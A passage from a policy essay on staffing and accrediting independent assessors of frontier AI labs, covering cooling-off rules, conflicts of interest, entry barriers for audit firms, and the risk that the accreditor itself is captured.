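The narrower rule more than triples the pool if the spread is even. If it is uneven, the rule helps least at Lab A, which trained most of the field, and Lab A's former staff make up 25 of the 39 people eligible to assess each of the other labs. Some may apply Lab A's habits without noticing. Others may still own shares in Lab A and would gain if a competitor got a bad report, so the narrower rule should come with limits on assessors owning shares in competitors of the lab they assess.

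California's AB 1405 is closer to the narrower rule, though its ban lasts only 12 months. It's impossible to say how many people the ban excludes for each lab without knowing where assessment staff have worked. California could find out by asking assessors to list their staff's recent employers when they register.

If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting those who recently left a lab work as subcontractors on specific technical tasks, but not lead audits. In the example, the ten people without recent lab ties could each lead a team, and the other 30 could contribute as specialists. However, a leader might be in charge in name only while a subcontractor does all the real work. Requiring leaders to sign their findings may help, since this has improved results in financial auditing.

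A cooling-off period can also apply to people leaving an assessor. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology called for rules to keep auditors out of the industry for several years, in a comment that NTIA, an American government agency, quotes in its work on AI accountability. Like the 12-month ban that California dropped, such rules could deter people who hope to work at a lab later from joining an assessor.

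People also object to ties other than those to labs. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to do as much good as they can and takes the dangers of AI very seriously. A cooling-off rule would not satisfy these critics, because someone can share the movement's views without having worked for a lab. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes public registers of affiliations and financial stakes, which would at least let people judge such ties for themselves.

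### The accreditor needs experts too

A new accreditor would have to hire from the same pool. If it took five of the 40 people in the example, 35 would be left for assessments. If it also refused to hire recent lab staff, those five would be half of the ten people who could work under the strict rule.

However, much of an accreditor's work doesn't require experts on frontier models. An accountant or lawyer can check who paid for an audit, whether the contract let the developer change the conclusions, and whether the report explains the methods well enough for someone else to repeat them. The accreditor could hire a second assessor for the technical parts. It would still need a few technical experts of its own, because without them it might overlook problems that don't break any procedure, as ASI did with forest audits.

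The pool of assessors can also grow. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that the main safety evaluation organisations had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI. Apollo Research had about 15 to 20, while Britain's AISI had more than 100 technical staff. Universities, accounting firms and companies that test computer security employ far more people with some of the necessary skills. Mixed teams of auditors and AI specialists could start work before enough people have mastered both subjects.

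This does not help much in the first year or two, when the accreditor will have to rely on insiders to decide what newcomers need to know.

### Who gains from strict entry rules

Established auditors are among those asking for strict rules. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN argues that a credible market protects the public and stops careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. A-LIGN, like Desai's firm Schellman, would probably benefit if new firms found it harder to enter the market.

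Sullivan is right about the danger of undercutting, but the effect of entry rules depends on what applicants must show. Requiring a long track record favours established firms, and Koivula and Tlaie include a track record in testing AI systems among their suggested criteria for the fund. An accreditor could instead give applicants a model with several hidden flaws and see how many they find, which a new firm with capable staff could pass in its first month.

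Limits on the number of assessors are harder to defend. Connecticut's pilot allows the state to approve up to five IVOs, according to AI Frontiers. A cap makes a pilot easier to supervise, but if it became permanent, it would protect the first five firms from competition and make the state reluctant to remove any of them. The limited roles for unaccredited people in Brundage's proposal and the clearinghouse's support for new firms would both make it easier for new assessors to enter the field.

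### Public bodies can be captured too

Putting a public body in charge reduces the labs' direct control over assessors, but it doesn't rule out capture. Manheim and colleagues cite drug regulation as a warning that an industry can capture its regulator. An AI accreditor would face lobbying from a few very rich companies, and its staff might hope to work for them. A government might also want a favourable report on a model its army uses, or an unfavourable one on a company it dislikes.

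One response is to make several bodies watch one another. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes an industry body under federal supervision, and Google adopted a version of the idea in June 2026. The proposed body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American securities firms. The Cato Institute (2026) explains that FINRA and its predecessors relied on people from the industry to write rules, inspect firms and expel members. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervised these bodies and reviewed their rules.

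To get its way, a lab would then have to influence both the industry body and the government agency. But the industry would write the first draft of the rules, and the agency would need enough expertise to notice what was missing. Brundage's version, with many board members from outside AI and auditing, gives the labs less influence at the start. Having several governments appoint the board would also protect it from pressure by any one of them, though it might slow its decisions.

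A partly captured accreditor could still improve on the present arrangement. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that the public knows about the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 only because the companies disclosed them. This is a good argument, although it is partly an argument for the system promoted by Fathom, which Freedman runs. An accreditor that inspects only finished audits would probably have missed these incidents too. To find them, an assessor would have needed continuing access to the labs' internal tests and the right to report what it saw.
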